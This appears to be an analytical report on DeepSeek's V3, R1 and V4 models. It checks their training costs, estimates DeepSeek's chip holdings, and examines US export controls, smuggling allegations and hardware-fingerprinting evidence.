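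340 trillion ÷ 1,500 trillion ≈ 23%

This is not an impressive figure. Epoch AI thought the real puzzle about V3 was why the training had cost so much, and worked through the likely reason, the traffic between chips. A token's data goes to eight experts in each of the 58 layers. The data for one token is a list of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes each. One outward trip for the whole training set comes to:

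2 × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

Sending all of this data over the links between servers would take a little over 11 days if each chip received 50 gigabytes per second. But the results also have to come back, and adjusting the parameters requires the same traffic again. Communication alone could have taken more than the 55 days that DeepSeek reported for the whole run.

DeepSeek avoided this by using DualPipe and limiting each token to four servers. According to the V3 report, it also sent the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers, which halves Epoch AI's figure for that transfer. Even so, 23% is believable for a model that needs so much communication.

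### Why under-reporting was implausible

After R1 came out, many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding part of the training cost. If the company had used ten times as many GPU-hours as it reported, either its chips ran at about 2% of their peak speed or it trained V3 on about 148 trillion tokens. Utilisation of 2% would be hard to reconcile with the careful engineering described in the V3 report, and Epoch AI considered the reported 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of V3's size. At perfect utilisation, the main training would have needed about 610,000 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek reported.

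This check does not prove the exact cost, because outsiders could not count the training tokens. If DeepSeek had used 20 trillion, the real cost would have been about a third higher without contradicting anything outsiders could see. But nothing about the released model required a much higher cost, and people who alleged one had to explain what the extra chips were used for.

Much of the suspicion came from V3's benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, which over time lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with a larger Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, 11 times V3's total, and performed about as well as V3 or worse.

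Most of this gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on V3's hardware, reports 2,448 billion training operations per token for the Meta model and 250 billion for V3, a ratio of nearly ten. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, the design accounts for almost the whole difference in hours.

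Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek also published measurements that allow a second check. They reported that 2,048 H800s trained V3 on 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, as before. They counted 250 billion operations per token, a little more than the 222 billion that the rule of six gives, probably because the rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. Multiplying 250 billion by the daily tokens, then dividing by the number of chips and the seconds in a day, gives 385 trillion operations per second for each chip, exactly the speed they measured.

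These measurements also indicate that DeepSeek used a faster version of the H800 than Epoch AI had assumed. Zhao and colleagues put V3's utilisation at 39% to 44% of the chip's peak on 16-bit numbers, depending on how one counts the attention arithmetic. This implies a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second and an 8-bit peak of twice that. With this higher peak, V3's utilisation on Epoch AI's definition falls from 23% to about 17%. The cost does not change, because it depends on hours, but the case against under-reporting is slightly stronger, because the chips had even more spare capacity.

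All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent test, using formulas that start from the model's design. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives 13.4 trillion tokens for a model with 671 billion parameters. From that figure, the formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's total.

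The match on data may be partly luck, since the Chinchilla rule comes from models that, unlike DeepSeek's, use all their parameters for every token. The predicted cost was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because the calculation used a lower price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour.

### Estimating the cost of R1

V3's bill covered the base on which DeepSeek built R1. With no figure from DeepSeek for the rest, Epoch AI estimated the cost in January 2025 by counting the tokens that the model wrote during reinforcement learning:

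steps × questions per step × answers per question × average length

The paper's charts showed about 8,000 steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. The numbers of questions and answers were missing. Epoch AI borrowed them from DeepSeek's mathematics paper of February 2024, which had used 1,024 questions and 64 answers to each:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Epoch AI assumed eight operations per active parameter for each token. It assigned four to generating the token, twice the usual number, because V3's compressed attention needs extra arithmetic when the text is long. It assigned the other four to training on the token afterwards.

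2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a little under a fifth of the arithmetic in V3's main training. If the chips ran with the same efficiency in both, it would cost about $1 million.

Epoch AI tested the result against DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3 before discounts, so writing 2 trillion tokens should have cost it no more than $2.2 million, or $600,000 at the discounted price of $0.30. The schedule was also plausible. The steps have to run one after another and require writing about 32 million tokens in sequence, which takes seven or eight days at 50 tokens per second.

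The weakest assumption, as Epoch AI said at the time, was the borrowed batch size. It thought DeepSeek might well have used 512 questions instead of 1,024, which would halve the estimate. But DeepSeek had also run a second round of reinforcement learning to make R1 itself, which could double the estimate. Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything between V3 and R1, and thought that figure was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

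### The $294,000 in *Nature*

DeepSeek gave its own figure for R1's training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). The cost breakdown is in the supplement and in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper. DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs, a quarter of the number used to train V3, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. The table adds these stages to V3's, at DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

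| Stage | H800 hours | Cost | DeepSeek published it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | December 2024 |
| V3, longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | December 2024 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | December 2024 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 | September 2025 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 | September 2025 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 | September 2025 |
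| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 | |

The last three stages add up to 147,000 hours and $294,000. This total excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. It also excludes preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek mentioned just above its cost table without giving their cost.

Fine-tuning adds little to the training cost. The roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for R1 averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, two passes through them would take about 1,550 GPU hours and cost about $3,100.

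Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million was therefore more than three times too high, but its main conclusion that turning V3 into R1 had cost far less than training V3 was right. The revised paper also shows that the estimate was this close partly by luck. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Epoch AI's assumptions implied 524 million, nearly a hundred times as many.

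Epoch AI also overestimated utilisation, which offset most of the first error. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, 5.3 million of them would have needed about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed of V3's main training, that would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, but DeepSeek reported 101,000. Utilisation during R1-Zero's training must therefore have been about 1% on Epoch AI's scale, or 2% if the answers were twice as long. Epoch AI had assumed 23% and had dismissed even 5% as unrealistic. In the appendix to a later study, Denain and Wu allowed for utilisation between 1% and 10%, because chips in reinforcement learning spend much of their time generating text, which uses them inefficiently.

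A careful outsider got two important inputs badly wrong and still reached a useful answer, partly because of the cross-checks. DeepSeek's prices, for example, gave a rough ceiling that depended on the borrowed batch size but not on any guess about utilisation. Bringing R1's bill up to V3's would have required errors that were all in the same direction.

### What SemiAnalysis read into the silence

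On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the R1 paper's omission of the amount of compute used was "not an accident". They believed that generating the training examples and running the reinforcement learning had needed a lot of compute, and that publishing the amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public story suggested.

DeepSeek's later figures contradict this. The work after V3 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total, and ran on part of a cluster whose size DeepSeek had already published. Creating the training examples, which SemiAnalysis had singled out as expensive, took only 5,000 GPU-hours. Disclosing these numbers in January would have made DeepSeek look more economical, so the company had little reason to hide them.

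The numbers are DeepSeek's own, and they cover only the runs that led to the released models. If DeepSeek trained R1-Zero several times before it worked, the earlier attempts are missing. SemiAnalysis could still be right that the whole R1 project used much more compute than the final runs. But its argument was about what the R1 paper would have revealed, and Epoch AI's rough calculation was a better guide to that than a theory about DeepSeek's motives. Companies leave numbers out of papers for many reasons, and readers can often calculate a limit on a missing number from the published ones.

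DeepSeek's papers of January and August 2024 had already described its use of A100s, but CTV News reported that DeepSeek had acknowledged "for the first time" in the supplement that it owned them.

### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, but the V3 report gives enough detail to estimate the size of one trial. The trial compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two models, the larger of which was similar to V2, with its 21 billion active parameters. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training the larger model on a trillion tokens once in each format would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 8% of the compute used for V3's main training.

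Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made a wider count. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and V3 and added up the arithmetic behind the experiments published for each. Five of the techniques had come from DeepSeek:

| Technique | Published experiments, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Many small experts | 1.19 × 10²³ |
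| Compressed (latent) attention | 1.56 × 10²³ |
| Training the model to fill gaps in text | 0.86 × 10²³ |
| Balancing the experts without a penalty | 0.03 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 1.74 × 10²³ |

Together these come to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 16% of V3's main training. With the 8-bit trials, which are not listed, DeepSeek's published experiments would have used roughly a quarter as much computation as V3 itself.

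The true amount was certainly larger. Barnett calls such totals a lower bound because papers rarely describe failed experiments or early exploration. SemiAnalysis reported that latent attention alone had taken a team several months to develop. The count also covers only the main phase of training, so it leaves out work on reinforcement learning.

Before the market fell, a researcher who helps build the open OLMo models guessed in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that V3's experiments had used two to four times as much compute as the published run. At DeepSeek's price, that would be another $11 million to $22 million. He based his guess on laboratories' usual practice of trying ideas in a thousand or more small runs so that they waste little time at full size. His own team had trained about 1,000 versions of a model called Tülu 3 to settle on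 its post-training recipe, and only one of them would appear in a cost table like DeepSeek's.

He also pointed out that the bill left out the early R1 model whose examples had helped to train V3.

None of these sums includes staff costs. The V3 report had 139 technical authors, and Interconnects estimated that they cost well over $10 million a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of the other companies' models it examined most closely. A rental price for 2,048 chips also doesn't show what DeepSeek had invested in hardware. SemiAnalysis put the company's servers at about $1.6 billion, and compared using the $6 million figure to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

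### From one run to research compute

In January 2025, nobody outside the large labs had good data on how much of their compute went into final training runs. The evidence improved a year later, when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development.

Denain and Wu compared these disclosures with the models each company had released. They estimated the cost of each final run with a formula that works like the V3 check in reverse:

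cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For V3, utilisation could be calculated from the known GPU hours, but here Denain and Wu had to assume a utilisation to estimate the hours. They ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP counts. They matched each period of spending with models released a quarter later, since companies pay for research before its results appear. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

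| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Dividing V3's cost by each of these shares suggests how much a lab might spend on research compute for a run of that size. MiniMax's share gives about $25 million, Z.ai's about $45 million and OpenAI's about $58 million. These estimates are four to ten times the figure in the headlines, but still small by the standards of the American labs.

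These amounts are only illustrative, because the sample has just three companies and the uncertainty about each is wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than a final run does, so research may account for most of the spending but a smaller share of the FLOP.

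A company that follows others can skip some experiments because it already knows what works, which would raise the final run's share. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. It may or may not apply to DeepSeek, which followed OpenAI in reasoning models but developed much of V3's design itself.

Another difficulty is that the percentages cover everything a company trained in about a year, while $5.576 million is the cost of one model, V3. DeepSeek also trained V2 and a programming model based on it in 2024. By the rule of six, those two together needed about half as much arithmetic as V3, so applying the percentages to V3 alone probably underestimates the company's research compute for the year.

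### One run against a whole budget

In January 2025 people often compared DeepSeek's cost with numbers that measured something else. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of its released models. V3's $5.576 million is about one 900th of the first amount and one 90th of the second. Using the first amount instead of the second makes DeepSeek look ten times as efficient, even if every number is correct. The second comparison is still uneven, because OpenAI's $500 million paid for several models.

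In the same post, Interconnects compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. This was the fairest comparison available at the time, since Meta had also published its GPU-hours. At $2 per hour, Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours come to about $62 million, or 11 times V3's cost. SemiAnalysis put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. Mercer and colleagues repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each.

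A saving of about tenfold deserved attention. But as SemiAnalysis pointed out, Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions of dollars if a training run were its only expense.

People could have avoided confusing the cost of a training run with a whole budget, because DeepSeek had listed the excluded costs beside the total. But even a specialist could miss them. Interconnects first described the numbers in circulation as "not yet true", then added a note after a reader objected, saying that DeepSeek itself had said the costs were incomplete.

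The same thing happened when the *Nature* paper came out. Gibney explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but the line above the article in *Scientific American*'s reprint said DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* also mentioned the $6 million, but it presented the $294,000 as a refutation of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had predicted in 2024 that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. Amodei was forecasting the cost of much larger future models, whereas DeepSeek's figure covered the last few stages of training an existing model.

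## How many chips DeepSeek had, and why estimates differed

DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 and R1 but never said how many it owned. The 2,048 H800s in the V3 report are only a minimum, because developers seldom put their whole chip stock into one run. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis noted that it is hard to gather a large stock of chips in one place, and that Elon Musk's xAI was the only AI laboratory with all its chips at a single site. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared a stock spread over several locations and used it for trading, serving users and research.

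Serving users usually takes 60–80% of a company's computing power, according to a late January 2025 guest article for ChinaTalk by Sihao Huang and Lennart Heim, who leads research on computing power at RAND, an American policy institute. If DeepSeek had followed that pattern, and the 2,048 chips it used to train V3 were all that remained, it would have had between 5,000 and 10,000 chips in total. But it had few users before January 2025, and nobody outside knew what else it was running while it trained V3. The V3 run is therefore compatible with almost any total above 2,048.

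### One number, several claims

The firmest figure is the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021, because DeepSeek described that cluster in a paper of August 2024. CSIS cites an earlier Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many.

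Nearly all estimates of DeepSeek's newer chips use the number 50,000, but they differ on what those chips were. These chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and two versions made for China, the H800 and the H20. The claim in the November 2024 forum thread was about Hoppers of any kind. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Heim and Huang wrote that it "reportedly maintains a 50,000 H800 cluster", which changed the chip model and put all the chips in one cluster.

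On 31 January Patel and colleagues published a breakdown and objected to the H100 version. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers, of which about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. The rest were H20s. These have much slower arithmetic than the H100, by a factor of 6.7 according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Heim and Ashley Lin. Converting the breakdown into H100s gives:

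10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 ÷ 6.7) ≈ 24,500

| Source | Claim about Hopper chips | Arithmetic, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | About 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| Heim and Huang | A cluster of 50,000 H800s | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | About 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s | 24,500 |

By Wang's account, DeepSeek had about twice as much computing power for training as SemiAnalysis estimated. The gap is smaller for serving users, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, because the H20 has more of it than the H100.

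The estimate also became firmer as others repeated it. Patel and colleagues qualified their numbers with "around" and "about", and mentioned that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order. CSIS gave the same numbers as minimums and did not mention any chips on order.

Readers could check whether the price per chip in the SemiAnalysis estimate was plausible, but not the number of chips. The estimate put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, or roughly $27,000 for each of 60,000 chips. High-Flyer's data centres had cost about $18,000 per A100, and Hoppers are newer and more expensive, so the average price is believable. Patel and colleagues were confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and $500 million is less than a third of their estimate. They added $944 million for operating the clusters but did not say in their discussion how many years that covered, so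 readers could not add the two sums to find what DeepSeek had spent by January 2025.

Two days before the SemiAnalysis article, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) called the suggestion that DeepSeek had undisclosed computing power "as yet unsubstantiated". The SemiAnalysis breakdown was more specific than earlier claims, but CSIS says it was based on anonymous industry sources, so outsiders still could not confirm it.

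After R1 made DeepSeek's app popular, the company suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was far more likely. The outages are therefore a small clue to how many chips DeepSeek had. A shortage would be a little surprising if it already had 30,000 H20s, which are well suited to serving users, and easier to understand if many of them were still on order.

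### What DeepSeek could buy legally

The model of chip mattered as much as the number, because American export rules treated each model differently. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of links between chips. The restrictions covered the A100 and H100. According to CSIS, officials expected Chinese buyers to use the V100, released in 2017, instead, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a replacement.

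Nvidia needed far less time because it could alter chips it had already designed. Its chips contain electrical fuses that let the company disable defective parts. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on A100s to slow the links between chips without reducing processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 required a minor redesign.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not bar the two chips until October 2023. In the intervening year Nvidia reported more than $9 billion in sales to China, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

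The H20 was still legal to sell to China when R1 came out. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the US government had begun to require a licence for these sales, and announced in July that officials had promised to grant the licences.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence | SemiAnalysis estimate of DeepSeek's stock |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 10,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
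| H20 | Until April 2025 | 30,000 |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 |

On these numbers, DeepSeek could have bought 50,000 of its 60,000 chips legally. If Wang was right, all of its Hoppers were H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China. People who heard "50,000 Hoppers" and quoted it as "50,000 H100s" therefore cast suspicion on chips that DeepSeek could mostly have bought legally.

Even the 10,000 H100s would not prove that DeepSeek broke the export rules. CSIS says Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could not legally buy H100s either, but Heim and Huang note that the rules did not stop DeepSeek from renting time on chips in foreign data centres. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" its chips, which could include renting, although they believed it mostly ran its own data centres.

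DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 on H800s is credible, although, as CSIS acknowledges, the company would have had good reason to conceal any H100s it had obtained illegally. CSIS cites Ben Thompson's argument that many of DeepSeek's methods make sense mainly for chips with slow links. A company with a cluster of H100s would have had less reason to invent them. This supports DeepSeek's account of V3 but doesn't rule out that the company was using H100s for something else. CSIS also mentions Chinese press reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, but the company later stated in *Nature* that it had used 512 H800s.

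### Whether R1 showed that the controls had failed

Many commentators took R1 as evidence that the export controls did not work. Heim and Huang replied that it was too early to tell, because the controls had only begun to restrict the relevant chips in October 2023. DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the controls existed, and it trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia had designed to get around the first version of them.

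Heim and Huang expected the controls to have more effect later. Chinese companies were still using data centres with tens of thousands of chips bought before the restrictions, while American companies were building centres with hundreds of thousands. The controls would be tested when the Chinese centres needed replacing, or if the next generation of models required 100,000 chips. Heim and Huang also thought that controls could do little to stop a single training run, but expected them to have more effect on a whole industry, which needs chips to serve customers, generate training data and try out ideas.

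DeepSeek's efficiency did not change their view. A more efficient method lets a small company reach an existing level of capability, but a company with more chips can use the same method to exceed that level. They also suspected that DeepSeek had needed many chips for the experiments that led to its efficient methods.

Brookings argued the opposite, that the controls had helped produce the progress they were supposed to slow. It reasoned that Chinese engineers could not solve problems by adding more chips, so they had to use the ones they had more efficiently, while American companies felt less pressure to do so. Brookings also named the black market in chips and the ease of renting computing power abroad as weaknesses in the controls.

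In *DeepSeek's Lesson*, RAND answered that American companies also work hard on efficiency, and that a shortage of chips limits the experiments that lead to better methods. If scarcity produced the best research, it argued, small start-ups would lead instead of companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. That sum matches the SemiAnalysis estimate, so RAND's argument depended partly on a number that nobody outside DeepSeek could verify.

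CSIS added that high-frequency trading had made High-Flyer obsessive about computing efficiency before the controls existed. The August 2024 paper on the A100 cluster supports this, since High-Flyer chose cheaper versions of the chip and a simpler network in 2021, when its purchases were still unrestricted.

But CSIS's point does not cover the V3 report's methods for limiting and hiding the traffic between chips. These were especially valuable on the H800, whose links were slower because of the October 2022 rules. Brookings was therefore probably right that the controls had encouraged this part of the work. That does not mean DeepSeek would have achieved less with better chips. Liang evidently did not think so, since he said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

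Liang also said that DeepSeek needed up to four times as much computing power as its foreign rivals to get the same results. CSIS attributed this to DeepSeek's use of H800s instead of H100s. But in the longer quotation given by Heim and Huang, half of the disadvantage comes from data efficiency, meaning that DeepSeek needed twice as much training data. The H800's slower links between chips cannot explain that, so Liang was also describing a gap in methods. In December, V3 showed that his researchers had closed much of that gap.

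Brookings judged the controls by what DeepSeek had achieved, while Heim and Huang compared its achievements with what it might have done with unlimited chips. Nobody could observe that alternative, which makes their position hard to refute. But they named conditions under which the controls should matter more, and DeepSeek's next major model would partly test that prediction.

### Allegations of smuggling

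Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle H100s while they could buy H800s. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told it that large operations were under way by early 2024. That summer The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of more than $100 million in completed sales to China. In December the outlet reported that smugglers tried to deceive inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

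A black market on that scale shows that DeepSeek could have obtained H100s. American officials went further and accused the company directly.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of chips that were then under export restrictions. This could describe H800s that DeepSeek had bought legally before October 2023. The committee also asked Nvidia about its sales in China and Southeast Asia, which suggests that the committee did not yet know how DeepSeek had acquired its chips. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's instructions on what it could sell and where.

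In June 2025, a senior State Department official speaking anonymously made a more specific allegation to Reuters, that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get access to chips it could not legally import. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* summarises the interview. According to its headline, DeepSeek evaded the controls, but the official described only an attempt to use shell companies, which may or may not have succeeded, and the summary mentions no documents or company names. Nvidia told Reuters that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek's papers also name only H800s for V3 and R1.

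In September 2026, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the wider trade, describing sales to China worth billions of dollars. In October, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) described gaps that American officials had reportedly found in Nvidia's checks on its customers. By then the argument about DeepSeek had shifted from the H100 to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which require an American licence to export to China.

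### The chips behind V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and press reports immediately disagreed about its hardware. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with 'full support'*, wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The same day, Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model built on Chinese* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Ascend chips. According to Quartz, Huawei acknowledged that its processors had played a role in training, but outsiders did not know how the training had been divided between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

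DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does not support Gordon's version. Its account of the training setup gives token counts, batch sizes and learning rates for both versions of the model, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, but does not name a chip. The V3 report gave the chip type, cluster size and GPU-hours.

Huawei does appear in a passage about a method for hiding communication between chips behind computation. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and most inference tasks, which involve running a finished model, ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek wrote the code it released for the method in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and checked some of its other software against handwritten CUDA versions. The report shows that DeepSeek had prepared parts of V4 to run on Huawei chips but still did much of its engineering for Nvidia's. It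 does not show whether Huawei chips were used in any stage of training.

The kind of calculation that worked for V3's cost cannot settle the matter either. V4-Pro uses 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3. At the speed each H800 reached in V3's training, 2,048 of them would take a little over five months, and 10,000 would take about 33 days. If the SemiAnalysis estimate of 10,000 H800s was right, DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on chips it had bought legally years earlier. The model's size therefore doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

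The best evidence came in November 2026 from the model's published parameters. Before training begins, a developer fills a model with random numbers. These numbers depend partly on the chip that generates them, and training does not completely erase them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered traces of these numbers and searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for one that would reproduce them.

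V3 matched the Hopper generation. V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 processor cores, the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, the GB200 or GB300. With so many combinations, some would match by accident. DePue expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. For each of the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell, the strongest evidence was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue confirmed the V4-Flash match on a real Blackwell chip.

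This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, much stronger than the anonymous claims of earlier years. It is weaker evidence about training, because a company could create a model's starting values on one kind of chip and train it on another. DePue says this himself, although he also says the six models read as "Blackwell-trained". Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* left the distinction out of its headline and called the chips "banned". Moving a new model to different hardware just after creating it would be odd, so DeepSeek probably did train most of V4 on Blackwell chips. Huawei's account could still be true if DeepSeek used Ascend chips for part of the later training.

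However, the method cannot resolve the older dispute about V3. It cannot distinguish among the H800, the H100 and the H200, a later Hopper chip, so DePue's result for V3 is equally compatible with DeepSeek's account and with the suspicion that the company secretly used H100s.

DePue also estimated that V4-Pro, DeepSeek's next major model, had needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. Heim and Huang had expected the controls to hurt if new models required 100,000 chips, but V4-Pro seems to have needed only a few thousand. They had also expected Chinese companies to have trouble replacing their old chips, but DeepSeek apparently found newer ones. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. Because the company apparently had Blackwell chips, that result doesn't show how a Chinese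 company would do if the controls kept it from getting them.

The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) raised the possibility that Chinese companies had used data centres abroad, and DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. If DeepSeek had a similar arrangement, its chips may never have entered China, and whether it broke any rule would depend on who owned the chips and the terms under which DeepSeek used them.

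## Whether R1 was cheaper or earlier than should have been expected

Even if DeepSeek reported its figures honestly, they could still be surprising. But developers need less compute every year to train an equally good model, and rivals usually copy a new kind of model within months. Observers should therefore have expected some fall in cost and some catching up by January 2025, and they had to work out how much of each to expect before they could judge whether R1 was remarkable.

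### How fast costs were falling

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. If the factor is 4, a model that takes 100 units of compute today will take 25 in a year's time. For other periods the formula is:

saving = yearly factor ^ (months ÷ 12)

The standard estimate in January 2025, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. It covered only pretraining. Epoch AI's commentary on the DeepSeek news, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*, used the same figure and added that better post-training would raise it.

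Patel and colleagues put the factor at 4 and wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for 10. The 10 seems to be a mistake. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year", up from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68. He mentioned tenfold gains only for rare single innovations and for the fall in price over the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

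### What the trend predicted for V3

V3 accounted for about 95% of the chip time behind R1, so R1's cost depends mostly on V3's. Two older models are useful comparisons for V3. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven and a half months before V3, and Patel and colleagues accepted that V3 performed better than GPT-4o. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3.

| Yearly factor | Expected saving on GPT-4o | Expected saving on Llama 3.1 405B |
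|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 4.2 times | 2.6 times |
| V3's apparent saving | about 12 times | 11 times |

The 11 is reliable, but the 12 is much less so. Meta and DeepSeek both published their GPU-hours, whereas OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training compute. The figure used for GPT-4o comes from a footnote in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, assuming that nearly all of it went into GPT-4o.

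On these numbers V3 was far cheaper than the trend predicted, even at the mistaken rate of 10. An elevenfold saving in five months corresponds to a yearly factor of more than 300. In December 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted by Simon Willison that V3's level of capability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs", about eight times as many as DeepSeek had used.

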